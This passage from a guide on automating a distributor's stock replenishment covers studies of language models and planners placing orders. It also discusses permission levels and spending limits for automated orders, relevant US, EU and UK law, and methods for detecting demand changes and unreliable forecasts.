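The following Monday, the software still uses a two-week lead time, so it counts her extra 50 cases as surplus and recommends ordering nothing. She has to override it again, and keep doing so every week until the delay ends. Changing the setting instead avoids this, but if nobody changes it back after the delay, the distributor will hold about 54 cases too many until someone notices. Temporary changes to settings should therefore have an end date.

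Neither car-parts experiment tested this kind of correction. The closest thing to a direct comparison of inputs and orders uses a language model instead of a human planner. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, by Jackie Baek and colleagues, presents InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems with one product each. In 720 of them, demand is artificial and follows one of ten patterns, such as a steady level, a sudden jump or a trend. The other 600 use sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or unreliably. In the unreliable case, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never to arrive. The critical fractile is 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95.

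The researchers compared four ways of ordering. A standard formula worked alone, or the model worked alone. In a third arrangement the model saw the formula's order and could change it, like a planner making an override. In the fourth it estimated demand and the other unknowns and left the order to the formula, like a planner adjusting inputs. The score is profit as a share of what a company would earn by meeting all demand and never holding leftover stock, so even an excellent method falls well short of 1. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

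| Who decides | All problems | Reliable delivery, artificial demand | Reliable delivery, H&M demand | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model changes the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model sets the formula's inputs | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

Changing the final order worked best overall, but only because of the unreliable deliveries. The formula counts lost orders as stock in transit even when demand estimates improve, but someone who controls the final order can buy more to make up for them. When deliveries were reliable and the formula suited the problem, changing the inputs worked better. Losing a quarter of all orders without notice is also an extreme test, because a wholesaler would normally hear about a missing truck and correct the stock record.

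The model also had a weakness similar to people's pull to the centre. As the fractile rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods that ended with stock left over rose by 12.7 percentage points with the formula alone, 10.5 when the model set the formula's inputs, 6.9 when the model changed the formula's order, and 2.8 with the model alone. The further the final order moved from the formula, the less it responded to costs, as in the punch example.

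The formula alone was best when demand fluctuated around a steady level, because the model sometimes treated noise as a change in demand. The formula alone did much worse when demand had a trend. For rising demand, it scored 0.626, against 0.791 when the model set its inputs. As a rough rule, then, the distributor's planners should correct the inputs when the software's calculation suits the situation. They should change the order itself only when the calculation leaves out something important that no input can express.

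### Approving each order or giving occasional guidance

Baek and colleagues then added people in a classroom game, where 69 participants managed up to three products based on real sales data, each in a different mode. The researchers randomly assigned the modes to the products and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants didn't finish, which left 187 plays.

In the first mode, participants saw the formula's recommendation and chose the order, as most planners do now, and scored 0.466. In the second, they also saw the language model's recommendation and its written reasoning before choosing, and scored 0.534. In the third, the model placed the orders, and participants could send it written guidance every four periods. That mode scored 0.464. Without people, the formula scored 0.376 on the same three products, and the model working from the formula's recommendation scored 0.482.

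Approving each order therefore worked better than either the automated pipeline or occasional guidance, and both differences are far too large to be chance variation between participants. Guidance did no better than leaving the model alone and may have done slightly worse, although the margins of error overlap. Baek and colleagues present the comparison as a test of Boute and Van Mieghem's distinction between control and oversight, and control did better here. But the game allowed only limited oversight, because participants who saw something go wrong had to wait for the next pause to send guidance, which the model could misunderstand. The researchers accept that better ways of giving guidance, or stronger models, could narrow or reverse the gap. They used small, fast models, and stronger ones are now available.

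An average gain could also arise without anyone outperforming both the model and their own unaided work, if weak participants copied the model and strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers couldn't check this person by person, but they could calculate the minimum share of people who gained from the combination. Suppose 90% of people would score 0.5 or less whether they worked without the model or left everything to it. If only 30% of those who work with the model score that low, at least 60% must have gained from the combination. The minimum share was 30%, 36% and 60% for the three products. The average gain per person was clearly positive for only one product, and for another it was slightly negative, though not significantly so.

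These results conflict with the 2020 car-parts experiment, where people who made the final decision made the results worse. The most likely reason is the quality of the recommendations. The classroom formula did not account for seasons or lost shipments, so participants had obvious mistakes to correct. A retailer's tool that has been in use for years probably makes fewer obvious mistakes.

Participants also had only the product description, dates and sales history that the model had, so their gains came from interpreting the same information differently and catching some of the model's errors. That is encouraging for working planners, who can do the same and may know more. But the game couldn't test whether planners' inside knowledge is useful, and nobody was pressing participants to order more.

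Three products is also a very small sample. The statistical tests show that another class would probably get similar results with these three, but not that the ranking would hold for other products, such as juice, brake pads or surgical gloves.

A planning department would find it hardest to reproduce the attention that participants gave each order. Participants managed one product at a time and saw the results of each order soon afterwards, while the distributor's five planners face 20,000 recommendations a week. Even if reading the model's reasoning took only a minute per order, their 100 hours would cover 6,000 orders. For the other 14,000, the relevant classroom score is 0.482, which the model achieved without people.

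## Which recommendations may execute automatically and which must not

Most of the distributor's 20,000 weekly orders will go out unread however its planners spend their 100 hours, but the distributor can choose which ones. Nobody has time to choose order by order, so the distributor has to sort recommendations into groups of similar ones, called decision classes. Each class needs a rule that the software can apply using data it already holds, such as an item's age, its supplier and whether the manufacturer still makes it.

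Gibson reports that Gartner advises labelling each decision strategic, tactical or operational, then weighing its value, complexity, risk and need for human judgement. The labels alone don't help much here. Reordering juice and reordering the only medicine that suits certain patients are both operational decisions, but a mistake with the medicine could put someone in hospital.

### Five questions about a mistake

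For each class, the distributor should imagine the software ordering far too much, and then far too little, and ask:

1. How much could the mistake cost?
2. Can anyone undo it, and until when?
3. How soon would somebody notice?
4. Would many items go wrong together?
5. Would people outside the company bear the harm?

Juice does well on most of these. Ordering 40 cases too many costs about $21, and even 400 too many costs about $380. Suppose the supplier accepts cancellations until it loads the truck at noon on Wednesday. If a planner finds the mistake on Thursday, it is too late to cancel, but the following Monday the software will count the surplus and order less. Stock will return to normal within weeks without anyone's help.

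Surplus juice is easy to notice because it stands in the aisle, but a shortage can stay hidden. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for a system that forecasts medicine sales, notes that a fall in sales may reflect lower demand or a lack of stock. Software that treats an empty shelf as weak demand will lower its forecast, order less and leave the shelf empty again.

An error in a number that several items share affects all of them. A bad forecast for juice affects only juice, but a wrong lead time for a supplier affects everything that supplier sells. The software works from the distributor's own margins and storage bills, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone has included it in the costs.

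The worst of the five answers should decide how much the software may do automatically. If the answers were combined into a total score, four reassuring ones could outweigh the worst.

### Why an order's value is a poor guide

Many approval rules are based only on money. For example, a manager must approve anything above $5,000. Such a rule is easy to apply and catches the occasional extra zero, but it misses some of the worst mistakes.

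Suppose the distributor also sells machine parts, and a bottling plant buys a $4 rubber seal from it. An order for ten seals comes to $40. If a seal fails and the distributor has no replacement, the plant's line stops for a shift. The plant loses $40,000, and the distributor loses a $2 margin. With a leftover cost of $1 a seal, the critical fractile is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67, so the software will set a stock level that runs out in one cycle out of three. If the distributor counted a hundredth of the plant's loss, or $400, as its own because the plant may take its business elsewhere, the fractile would be 400 ÷ 401, or more than 0.99.

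The best remedy here is to correct the shortage cost in the software. An approval step would do little, because a planner has no reason to examine a $40 order on a long list.

Medicines raise the same problem. Suppose the distributor supplies pharmacies with an epilepsy drug that some patients can't safely swap for another, and the software cuts the weekly order from 15 packs to 5. At $10 a pack, this reduces spending by $100, so a spending limit wouldn't stop it. Kazemzadeh and Naderi put both autonomous purchasing and the allocation of medicines outside the intended use of their system. They argue that a forecast alone isn't enough to decide a purchase that also depends on lead times, expiry dates and service policies.

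A money limit also makes managers review orders that hardly need it. If the distributor sells 1,000 cases of cola a week that cost the same as the juice, a manager must sign the $9,000 order every Monday. But if the software doubled the order by mistake, the surplus would cost only about $1,000, and the following week's sales would use it up.

### Permission levels and a register

A permission level defines what the software may do with a decision class. At the most permissive level, *execute*, it places the order without notifying anyone, though people can look it up. Under *execute and report*, it places the order and tells a named person in time to cancel it, which for the juice means before noon on Wednesday. Under *wait for approval*, it prepares the order but can't send it until a person releases it. Under *not act*, it may supply figures, but a person makes and enters the decision.

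The software can execute a class of recommendations automatically if a mistake costs little and the next order corrects it. If someone can undo the mistake but only for a limited time, the software should execute the recommendation and report it. If nobody can undo the mistake, or the harm is serious, the software should usually wait for approval. It shouldn't act at all when it lacks the facts the decision depends on, or when the law requires a person to act. If many items could go wrong together, their total should be limited, whichever of these levels applies.

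Requests for approval also need a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. The safest rule is usually to change nothing. If a request to buy a new product goes unanswered, the company doesn't buy it, and if a request to cut the seal order goes unanswered, the existing order stays in place.

The distributor's register might look like this:

| Decision class | Level | Limit | Owner | Reason |
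|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorders of stable items | Execute | $5,000 an order; each supplier's weekly total between half and one and a half times the usual | Replenishment manager | The next order corrects most mistakes |
| Transfers between the distributor's own warehouses | Execute and report | Two truckloads a day | Warehouse manager | The goods can come back, at the price of a second journey |
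| Parts and medicines without a ready substitute | Increases: execute and report. Cuts: wait for approval | Increases of up to $2,000 | Buyer for the range | A shortage usually does far more harm than a surplus |
| First order for a new product | Wait for approval | Any amount | Category buyer | The item has no sales history |
| Final purchase of a discontinued part | Wait for approval | Any amount | Spare parts manager | No later order can correct it |
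| Change to safety-stock policy | Wait for approval | Any change; the request must show the effect on total stock | Planning director | One setting changes hundreds of orders |
| Order from an unapproved supplier | Not act | None | Head of purchasing | The software knows nothing of the supplier's quality, finances or honesty |
| Order for Schedule II drugs | Not act | None | Authorised signatory | US law requires a person's signature |

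The level for parts and medicines depends on whether the change is an increase or a cut. Making a planner approve every extra seal would delay the orders that protect the bottling plant, so only cuts wait for approval. The register is less strict about medicines than Kazemzadeh and Naderi, who would not let any purchase run unattended. They have no field results to show which approach is safer, and a company could reasonably follow theirs. The $2,000 limit matters most during a national shortage, when extra stock for the distributor's customers may leave patients elsewhere without any.

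The final purchase of a discontinued part can look harmless because the order is small. Suppose a $60 circuit board for shop refrigerators is about to go out of production, and the software forecasts that a distributor will sell 50 more over five years. The order comes to $3,000. If that is 15 boards too many, the distributor wastes $900. If it is 15 too few, 15 shops may each have to buy a new refrigerator for $1,500, a total of $22,500, and nobody will notice the mistake for years. The software can calculate the quantity, but the spare parts manager may know that a large customer is about to replace its refrigerators.

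Recommendations for new products wait for approval because the software has little data on them. Established products can also have this problem, which the next section covers. Recommendations to use unapproved suppliers wait for a different reason. Even with an excellent demand forecast and a low price, the software may have no information about whether the supplier's factory is safe or its bank account is genuine.

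The distributor should check that its planners have time for the work assigned to them in the register. Suppose 19,300 of the 20,000 orders are routine and 500 are for items without a ready substitute, of which 120 are cuts. The other 200 are 150 first orders, 20 final purchases, 10 orders from unapproved suppliers and 20 orders for Schedule II drugs. People must decide the 120 cuts and these 200 orders, or 320 in total. If a final purchase takes an hour and each of the others takes ten minutes, they use 70 of the 100 hours. The remaining 30 hours allow 180 checks on other orders that look odd. A later section explains how to choose them. If the total were 150 hours, the distributor would have to let another class of orders execute automatically or hire someone, because planners who are 50 hours short will approve orders without reading them.

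### Why limits per order need a limit on the total

Suppose the distributor buys 2,000 slow-selling items from one supplier and reorders each of them weekly. Weekly sales of each item are about $89, at cost. The supplier delivers in 7 days, but someone enters the lead time as 70. The software plans for 63 extra days, or nine weeks, and adds 9 × $89, or about $800, to every order. Extra safety stock would raise the figure further.

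An order that should have been $89 is now $889, which doesn't look unusual at a company whose average order is $900. Every order is well below the $5,000 limit, so they all pass the check. Across 2,000 items, the distributor has committed an extra $1.6 million.

A limit on the company's total weekly spending might not catch the error either. The usual total is $18 million, so an extra $1.6 million raises it by about 9%, and a limit set 10% above normal would let it through. But the total for this supplier rises from $178,000 to almost $1.8 million. The distributor should therefore set total limits for groups of orders that could go wrong for the same reason, such as all orders to one supplier or all orders that depend on a setting someone has just changed.

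The software should also add up all the orders in a batch before releasing any of them. It can then hold the batch if the total is too high and alert one person, who may find the wrong lead time in ten minutes. Checking the 2,000 orders individually would take 333 hours. If the software instead sends orders one at a time and stops at one and a half times the supplier's usual total, about 300 inflated orders will already have gone out, with a combined excess of some $240,000.

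Another safeguard could hold any order more than three times the item's usual size. It would catch this error but not a lead time entered as 14 days, which would only double each order. However, the supplier's total would also double, to $356,000, and exceed its limit.

The distributor might recover much of the $1.6 million if the goods don't spoil quickly, because it can stop ordering them for about nine weeks and will lose mainly the cost of storage and tied-up cash. If the goods are fresh juice, it may have to throw most of them away.

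Order totals need a lower limit too. Suppose goods shipped by sea have a lead time of 70 days, but someone enters 7. Orders shrink without triggering a spending limit, and by the time the shelves are empty, new stock is ten weeks away. Both the upper and lower limits should change with the season. Otherwise the software will hold every large batch before Christmas, and planners will learn to release them without checking.

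### Who may change a rule, stop the software and answer for its orders

Anyone who can edit the register can bypass its limits. The owner of a class may propose a new limit, but someone who doesn't benefit from the change should approve it. A replenishment manager whose bonus depends on full shelves, for example, will easily find reasons to allow larger orders.

The record of each change should show the old and new values, who proposed and approved the change, the reason and, if it is temporary, the end date. Before the change takes effect, the owner can apply it to last Monday's recommendations and see how many more would have executed automatically.

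US rules on electronic orders for controlled drugs strictly control software changes. Under *Requirements for systems used to process digitally signed orders*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), a software developer needs a new independent audit whenever it changes how its system signs or verifies orders. The system must also prevent anyone from bypassing a finding that an order is invalid. The distributor doesn't need an independent audit for every new juice limit, but it could copy the ban on bypassing checks, because planners in a hurry will skip them if they can.

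For individual decisions, Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose keeping the software's original figure, the versions of the data and model behind it, and the planner's signed adjustment. Otherwise someone may later blame the model for a planner's change. In their design, the model can produce a forecast but isn't authorized to publish it, and the system holds back missing or malformed forecasts. The system also has to prevent a repeated transmission from creating a duplicate record. This matters even more for orders, because if a supplier's confirmation of an order for 100 cases of juice gets lost and the software sends the order again, 200 cases may arrive.

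Any planner should be able to stop a class of recommendations from executing automatically, immediately and without permission, because an unnecessary delay of an hour does little harm. Restarting it should require the owner's agreement. Stopping all orders for a week would leave many shelves empty, so planners need to be able to stop a single class or supplier.

The owner of a class answers for what the software does in it unattended. She has to explain a mistake, put it right with the customer or supplier, and change the rule if the rule caused it. In the lead-time example, a clerk made the typing error, but the owner answers for a process in which one such error could commit $1.6 million. If nobody owns the class, the clerk can blame the software, the IT department can blame the clerk, and the planners can truthfully say they never saw the orders. In fairness to the owner, the company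 has to give her the results and the power to tighten the limits.

### How much to automate

The best argument for wide automation is that waiting for approval costs money even when the planner changes nothing. If the juice order waits a week for a signature, the distributor can expect to lose about 50 sales, or $150 in margin, which is seven times the cost of ordering 40 cases too many. Overrides can also do harm, as they did in the 2020 car-parts experiment. And if planners had to approve every order, they would have only seconds for each, too little time to check it properly, and the distributor would still lose sales to the delay.

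Speed matters most in a crisis. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) says that software can now detect a disruption, choose a response and carry it out in minutes, where companies once needed days. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells planning software, and the article relies on forecasts and consultants' estimates, not on trials. Still, software can start looking for another route as soon as a port closes, even if the planner is asleep.

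The best argument for requiring approvals is that they may prevent rare disasters. Field experiments that last weeks or months measure ordinary decisions, so a company can learn little from their averages about a mistake that happens once in five years. If releasing routine orders without approval saves the distributor $1 per order, it saves about $1 million a year, but a single lead-time error on perishable goods could cost that much.

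Software also repeats a mistake everywhere at once, whereas five planners are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time. The problem can extend beyond one company, and Gieger and Metzger themselves warn that organisations with similar data and software could all turn to the same suppliers, carriers or stock. A buyer may discover this by phoning the supplier and learning that competitors have already called.

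But approvers can prevent a disaster only if they have the time and information to refuse an order, and the distributor's planners have both for at most a few hundred orders a week. The case for automating routine reorders is therefore much stronger than the case for approving each one, and limits on combined order totals guard better than individual approvals against an error that affects many orders at once. The case for human review is stronger for final purchases and first orders, because there are few enough for planners to read, and the software can't correct a final purchase with a later order or base a first order on past sales.

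### Where the law requires a person

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Its eight high-risk areas include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and ordinary stock replenishment doesn't belong to any of them. Critical infrastructure comes closest, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft European Commission guidance, explains that this category covers only safety components used in digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The organisation using the system must also have official status as a "critical entity". Systems that optimise cost or performance fall outside the category. The Commission's examples of systems that aren't high-risk include one quite close to demand planning, which forecasts energy demand for a grid whose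 core safety functions run separately.

However, a system can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even when its purpose is unrelated to safety, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte. A water company whose software orders treatment chemicals should therefore take legal advice before assuming that the Act doesn't apply.

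The employment category could also affect a planning department. If the distributor used AI to rate its planners by their overrides, the rating system might well be high-risk even though the ordering system isn't. Having a manager approve the ratings probably wouldn't change that. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that gives a specific recommendation on a case doesn't qualify for the exemption for "preparatory" tasks. Systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their performance at work, can't use any of the exemptions. The Commission distinguishes this from assessing goods, as when customs software checks consignments for risk without profiling anyone.

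The oversight duties don't apply yet. An amending EU regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

US law requires an authorised person to sign when the distributor orders drugs in Schedules I and II, the most tightly controlled groups. If a company uses the paper form, the signer must be an officer or someone with a power of attorney, under a clarification in force since 20 March 2026 (Houck, 2026, *DEA Fine Tunes Power of Attorney and DEA-222 Requirements*). For electronic orders, the eCFR's *Requirements for storing and using a private key for digitally signing orders* allow only the holder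 of the signing certificate to use its private key. The planning software can work out the quantity and fill in the order, but on a plain reading of the rule it can't sign.

Even this rule ensures only that a person is present. The system must ask for the signer's password again after ten minutes of inactivity, but the requirements don't set how long she must spend on an order. The distributor has to arrange a proper check itself.

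A separate rule covers orders the distributor receives from pharmacies and other customers. The rule (eCFR, current to July 2026) requires the distributor to run a system that identifies suspicious orders of controlled drugs and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern. The rule doesn't require a person to read every order, and DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* confirms that companies don't have to set quantity thresholds. The distributor should also keep suspicious orders out of its sales forecasts. Otherwise, when a pharmacy orders five times its usual quantity of an opioid, the software may treat the order as a rise in demand and recommend buying more.

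British grocery law is the most relevant to automated changes of supplier. Under the *Groceries Supply Code of Practice* (2009), a retailer "de-lists" a supplier if it stops buying from that supplier or significantly reduces the volume it buys. The significance of a cut depends on how much the supplier sells to the retailer, not on the retailer's total purchases. Suppose a supermarket's software moves 30% of its orders for 40 products from a small bakery to a cheaper rival. Each order changes by less than £200, too little to trigger a spending limit, but the bakery loses nearly a third of its sales to that supermarket. The software may have de-listed the bakery without anyone at the supermarket knowing.

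Before de-listing a supplier, a retailer must have a genuine commercial reason, give reasonable notice with written reasons, and offer a review by a senior buyer and an interview with its compliance officer. The Code doesn't forbid software from recommending the cut, but people must conduct the review and interview. The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Guidance on De-listing practice* also rejects a "one-size-fits-all" approach and stresses buyers' authority to negotiate case by case. A supermarket should therefore track the total volume it buys from each supplier and require approval for large cuts.

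A person who reviews a decision may not do so with an open mind. In FSP's *Are retailers following the rules*, a law firm says senior buyers almost inevitably support their buyers' decisions. Lawyers mostly see the cases that go wrong, so reviewers may be more open-minded in general.

The Code also requires a retailer to compensate a supplier fully for costs caused by the retailer's forecasting errors, unless the retailer prepared the forecast in good faith, with due care and after consulting the supplier, or the supply agreement expressly rules out full compensation. If a retailer carelessly over-orders at a promotional price and later sells the goods at full price, it owes the supplier the difference between the promotional and normal wholesale prices. A supermarket that sends out forecasts nobody has read may find it harder to show due care.

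The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Code Confident pack* (2026) explains that the Code binds only retailers that the competition authority has designated, all with more than £1 billion a year in UK grocery turnover. The Code would impose no duties on a wholesaler like the distributor, but would protect it when it sells directly to one of those retailers.

Companies often set their own financial approval limits, which may not mention software. Suppose the distributor lets a buyer commit up to $50,000 and requires a director's signature above that. Each routine reorder is within the replenishment manager's authority, but together they total around $17 million a week, far more than she could sign for. The finance director should therefore approve the weekly total for routine reorders in writing and check whether any bank or supplier contract requires a named person to sign.

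## Recognising cases the model has little data on

The rule that a planner approves the first order for a new product is easy to apply because the software records each product's age. But a product with ten years of sales can also face conditions that never occurred in those years. Both cases are poorly represented in the data the model learned from, so its past accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well it will do on them.

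### How a case becomes poorly represented

Some products have too few sales to forecast from. A new juice flavour has none, and a refrigerator part may have sold four times in a year. Venkatachalam (2025), in *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting*, describes a vehicle maker's spare-parts business with about 6,000 parts in more than 90 countries, where 10% of the parts bring in roughly 80% of the revenue. Its planning system forecasts the high-revenue parts one at a time and groups the others with similar parts. The forecast for each grouped part can then use the whole group's sales history, which helps only if the parts sell in similar patterns.

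The model can also lack data on a familiar product when conditions change. The distributor has often sold the juice at 10% off but never at half price, so it has no record of what a half-price promotion does to sales. If the distributor changes bottlers, the software will keep planning with the old bottler's two-week lead time. The market can shift too, for example when a rival brand disappears and its customers switch to the juice.

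In other cases the records exist but are wrong. During a stockout, recorded sales stop even if customers still want the product. If a forklift crushes a pallet and nobody updates the stock count, the software will order too little. Kazemzadeh and Naderi want the sales record to show why a day has zero sales. A zero from a day when the product was on sale is information about demand, but a closed outlet, a missing data feed or an empty shelf can also produce a zero.

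### What safety stock can't cover

The distributor's 23 cases of safety stock for the juice are based on past forecast errors, so they cover only errors of a size that has occurred before.

Suppose the rival brand disappears and demand jumps from 50 cases a week to 80. Over three weeks shops want 240 cases, but the distributor has 173, so it loses 67 sales, or $201 in margin. Under the old conditions, demand that high would have occurred about once in 200 cycles. Raising the service target to 95% would still leave the distributor 33 cases short, and it would have to carry the extra stock in every cycle when nothing had changed.

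A model can have plenty of data on a product whose sales swing widely. If sales of a barbecue sauce have bounced between 10 and 90 cases a week for years, the software can measure how wrong its forecasts tend to be and hold enough stock to cover the errors. The swings alone are no reason to flag the order for review, though a planner with reliable information might still improve it.

### Counting past cases

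The simplest method is a minimum-history rule, which flags any product with fewer than a set number of weeks of sales. This minimum should depend on how well the software can estimate its own errors. For normally distributed errors, an estimate of their standard deviation from *n* weeks is typically off by a fraction 1 ÷ √(2(*n* − 1)). This fraction is 35% after five weeks, 14% after 26 and 10% after a year. Half a year is a reasonable minimum for the juice, since another six months would improve the estimate only slightly.

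For slow sellers, the distributor should count sales as well as weeks of data. Four sales in a year could come from a true average of about one to ten a year. The same kind of rule works for promotions and suppliers if the software counts past promotions with a similar discount or past deliveries from the same bottler.

A minimum-history rule misses products whose long history no longer applies, and it counts incorrect records towards the minimum. Short history also limits most of the methods below, because they need a record of normal conditions for comparison. Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), who propose a system for detecting changes in retail demand in *DriftGuard*, acknowledge that new products and new stores need a substitute for this record, such as a baseline from the whole category.

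### Measuring distance from past cases

Another method compares a case's inputs, such as price, season and discount, with those in the model's training data. For one order, a range check may be enough. If the deepest past discount on the juice is 20%, the software should flag a promotion at 50%.

For a group of orders, the software can compare how often each kind of case comes up. One common measure is the population stability index, which Alam and colleagues use. With *q* for the past share of each kind of case and *p* for its present share,

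index = sum over all kinds of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

If the share of the distributor's orders covered by promotions rises from 5% to 20%, the index is 0.15 × ln(4) − 0.15 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.23. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) gives 0.1 as the conventional threshold, so the software should flag the change.

Such a change may not make forecasts worse. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two ready-made forecasting models on nine shifts in road traffic data, such as the change from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the forecasts were at least as good after the shift as before it. The worst deterioration over time, an error up to 29% higher, came from the shift with the lowest distance score in its dataset.

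The explanation is that these models first rescale each series by its own recent average and spread. If *f* is the forecast from a series *x*, then for any positive *a* and any *b*,

*f*(*ax* + *b*) = *a* × *f*(*x*) + *b*

Once shops have been buying ten times as much juice for long enough to fill the model's window of recent history, the distance score is very large, but the rescaled series looks the same as before, so the percentage error doesn't change. Distance scores of this kind also ignore the order of the readings. If shops buy the same daily quantities on different days of the week, the score can stay at zero while the daily forecasts are badly wrong.

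Findings from traffic data may not apply to juice sales, and a forecasting method that doesn't rescale could perform badly when the level of sales changes. The distributor should ask its supplier whether its method rescales. Even if it does, a distance score can help planners decide which products to check, but it is a poor way to rank them by urgency.

### The width of the prediction interval

Many systems give a range with each forecast, and flagging the forecasts with the widest ranges seems natural. Conformal prediction is a popular way to calculate these ranges because it works with any forecasting model and doesn't assume normally distributed errors.

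The software sets aside *n* past weeks that it didn't use to build the model, forecasts them, and sorts the errors by size, ignoring their sign. To cover demand with probability 1 − α, it uses

interval = forecast ± the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 weeks set aside and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 33 cases, the juice interval runs from 17 to 83. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, the guarantee is that

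probability that demand falls inside the interval ≥ 1 − α

This holds if the new week is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 weeks is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The formula also requires at least nine weeks of history. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and no finite interval is guaranteed to have 90% coverage.

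When conditions change, new weeks are no longer exchangeable with past ones, and the coverage guarantee no longer holds. A change in the mix of cases can be enough to cause this. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how intervals cover too little when a harder group becomes more common. Suppose the intervals cover 93% of ordinary weeks and 33% of promotional ones. If 5% of weeks have promotions, overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%. If that share rises to 20%, coverage falls to 81%.

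The interval's width doesn't show this. In the simple version above, every juice interval extends 33 cases either side of the forecast, including the one for the half-price promotion. More elaborate versions vary the width between predictions, but *SteelAgent* (2026), a study of steel testing, found that this didn't help much. When the researchers held back all the data from one source, 90% intervals covered only 37.6% of the results. Across all the tests, coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0%, while the average width varied only between 357 and 412 megapascals.

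The software can partly correct its intervals by giving recent errors more weight. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this restores coverage only approximately, and how closely depends on the size of the drift. If the distributor knows that promotions have risen from 5% of weeks to 20%, it can also give errors from promotional weeks more weight. But it has no errors from half-price promotions to reweight, because it has never run one. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would therefore label intervals that are stale or based on too little data, so that planners don't mistake a narrow range for a reliable one.

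### Disagreement between models

The software can also run several forecasting methods on the same product and flag the product when the forecasts differ by more than usual. This works because the methods use history differently. *SynForecast* (2026) added a sudden, lasting jump to artificial monthly sales series and compared three methods. Repeating last year's figures went wrong only if the jump fell within the last year. A method fitted to the whole history coped well with a jump six months back. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was badly affected by any jump in that period.

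Suppose juice demand rose from 50 cases to 80 six weeks ago. Last year's figure for the same week is 50, exponential smoothing has reached 72, and the average of the last four weeks is 80. The 30-case gap between the lowest and highest forecasts is a clear sign that demand has changed. But on the Monday before the jump, all three methods forecast about 50, so their agreement did not mean the forecast was reliable.

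Models also agree when they share a mistake. If the sales record leaves out what shops wanted while the juice was out of stock, every method's forecast will be too low. Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn that models of different types can still make strongly correlated errors, because they use the same data and inputs.

### Adding up recent errors

Monitoring recent errors can catch changes that none of the inputs reveal, but only after sales figures arrive. The traditional measure is the tracking signal:

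tracking signal = sum of errors ÷ mean absolute error

Suppose juice sales exceed the forecast by 10, 12, 9 and 15 cases in four successive weeks. The errors sum to 46 and their mean size is 11.5. Dividing the sum by the mean size gives a signal of 4, a common alarm level. If the errors had been 10, −12, 9 and −15, the sum would have been −8 and the signal about −0.7. The forecasts would have been just as inaccurate, but would have shown little sign of a lasting bias.

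Over only four weeks, though, the signal reaches 4 whenever all the errors have the same sign, even if each error is only one case. If forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, this happens by chance to one product in eight, which would mean 2,500 false alarms across 20,000 products. The juice alarm is probably false too. Its weekly errors have a standard deviation of 20 cases, so a four-week total of 46 is not unusual. Calculating the mean absolute error over a longer period helps. For the juice, it is about 16 cases, which lowers the signal to 2.9.

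A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with small errors by subtracting an allowance each week:

new total = old total + this week's error − the usual error − allowance, or zero if that is negative

With a usual error of zero and an allowance of 5 cases, the juice total would rise from 5 to 12, then 16, then 26. Errors of one case a week would never raise it above zero. A second total, calculated with the signs of the errors reversed, catches forecasts that are too high.

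Alam and colleagues combined CUSUM with three other detectors. One compares recent errors with normal ones, another looks for changes in the inputs, and the third is a neural network trained on errors from stable periods. The system raises an alarm when at least three of the four detect a change. The researchers tested it on 30,490 series of Walmart sales, after altering the data for a fifth of the products from a known day onwards, for example by cutting demand by 20%. It caught 97.8% of the changes, after 4.2 days on average. Comparing errors alone caught 92% and took 12 days.

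Real changes may be more gradual than these and harder to separate from noise. The system had a false alarm rate of 3.2%. If that rate applied to all the distributor's recommendations, it would produce 640 false alarms a week, more than its planners can check.

No error monitor can detect demand that nobody recorded. If the distributor stocks only 30 cases of juice a week, sells all 30 and lowers its forecast to 30, the forecast error is zero every week, even if the shops wanted more.

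### Language models as monitors

A language model can judge from a chart of past sales whether a forecast is plausible. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon, tried this on 1,000 forecasts of Walmart sales. At first the models rated most of the forecasts unreasonable, so the researchers instructed them to flag only obvious errors. Even then, one model flagged 2% of the forecasts and another flagged nearly 40%.

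Flagged forecasts had a median error 17% to 74% higher than that of the others, depending on the model. But in a separate test on artificial data, the models were worst at detecting forecasts that left out the extra sales from a coming promotion, which is one of the main errors a distributor would want a monitor to catch.

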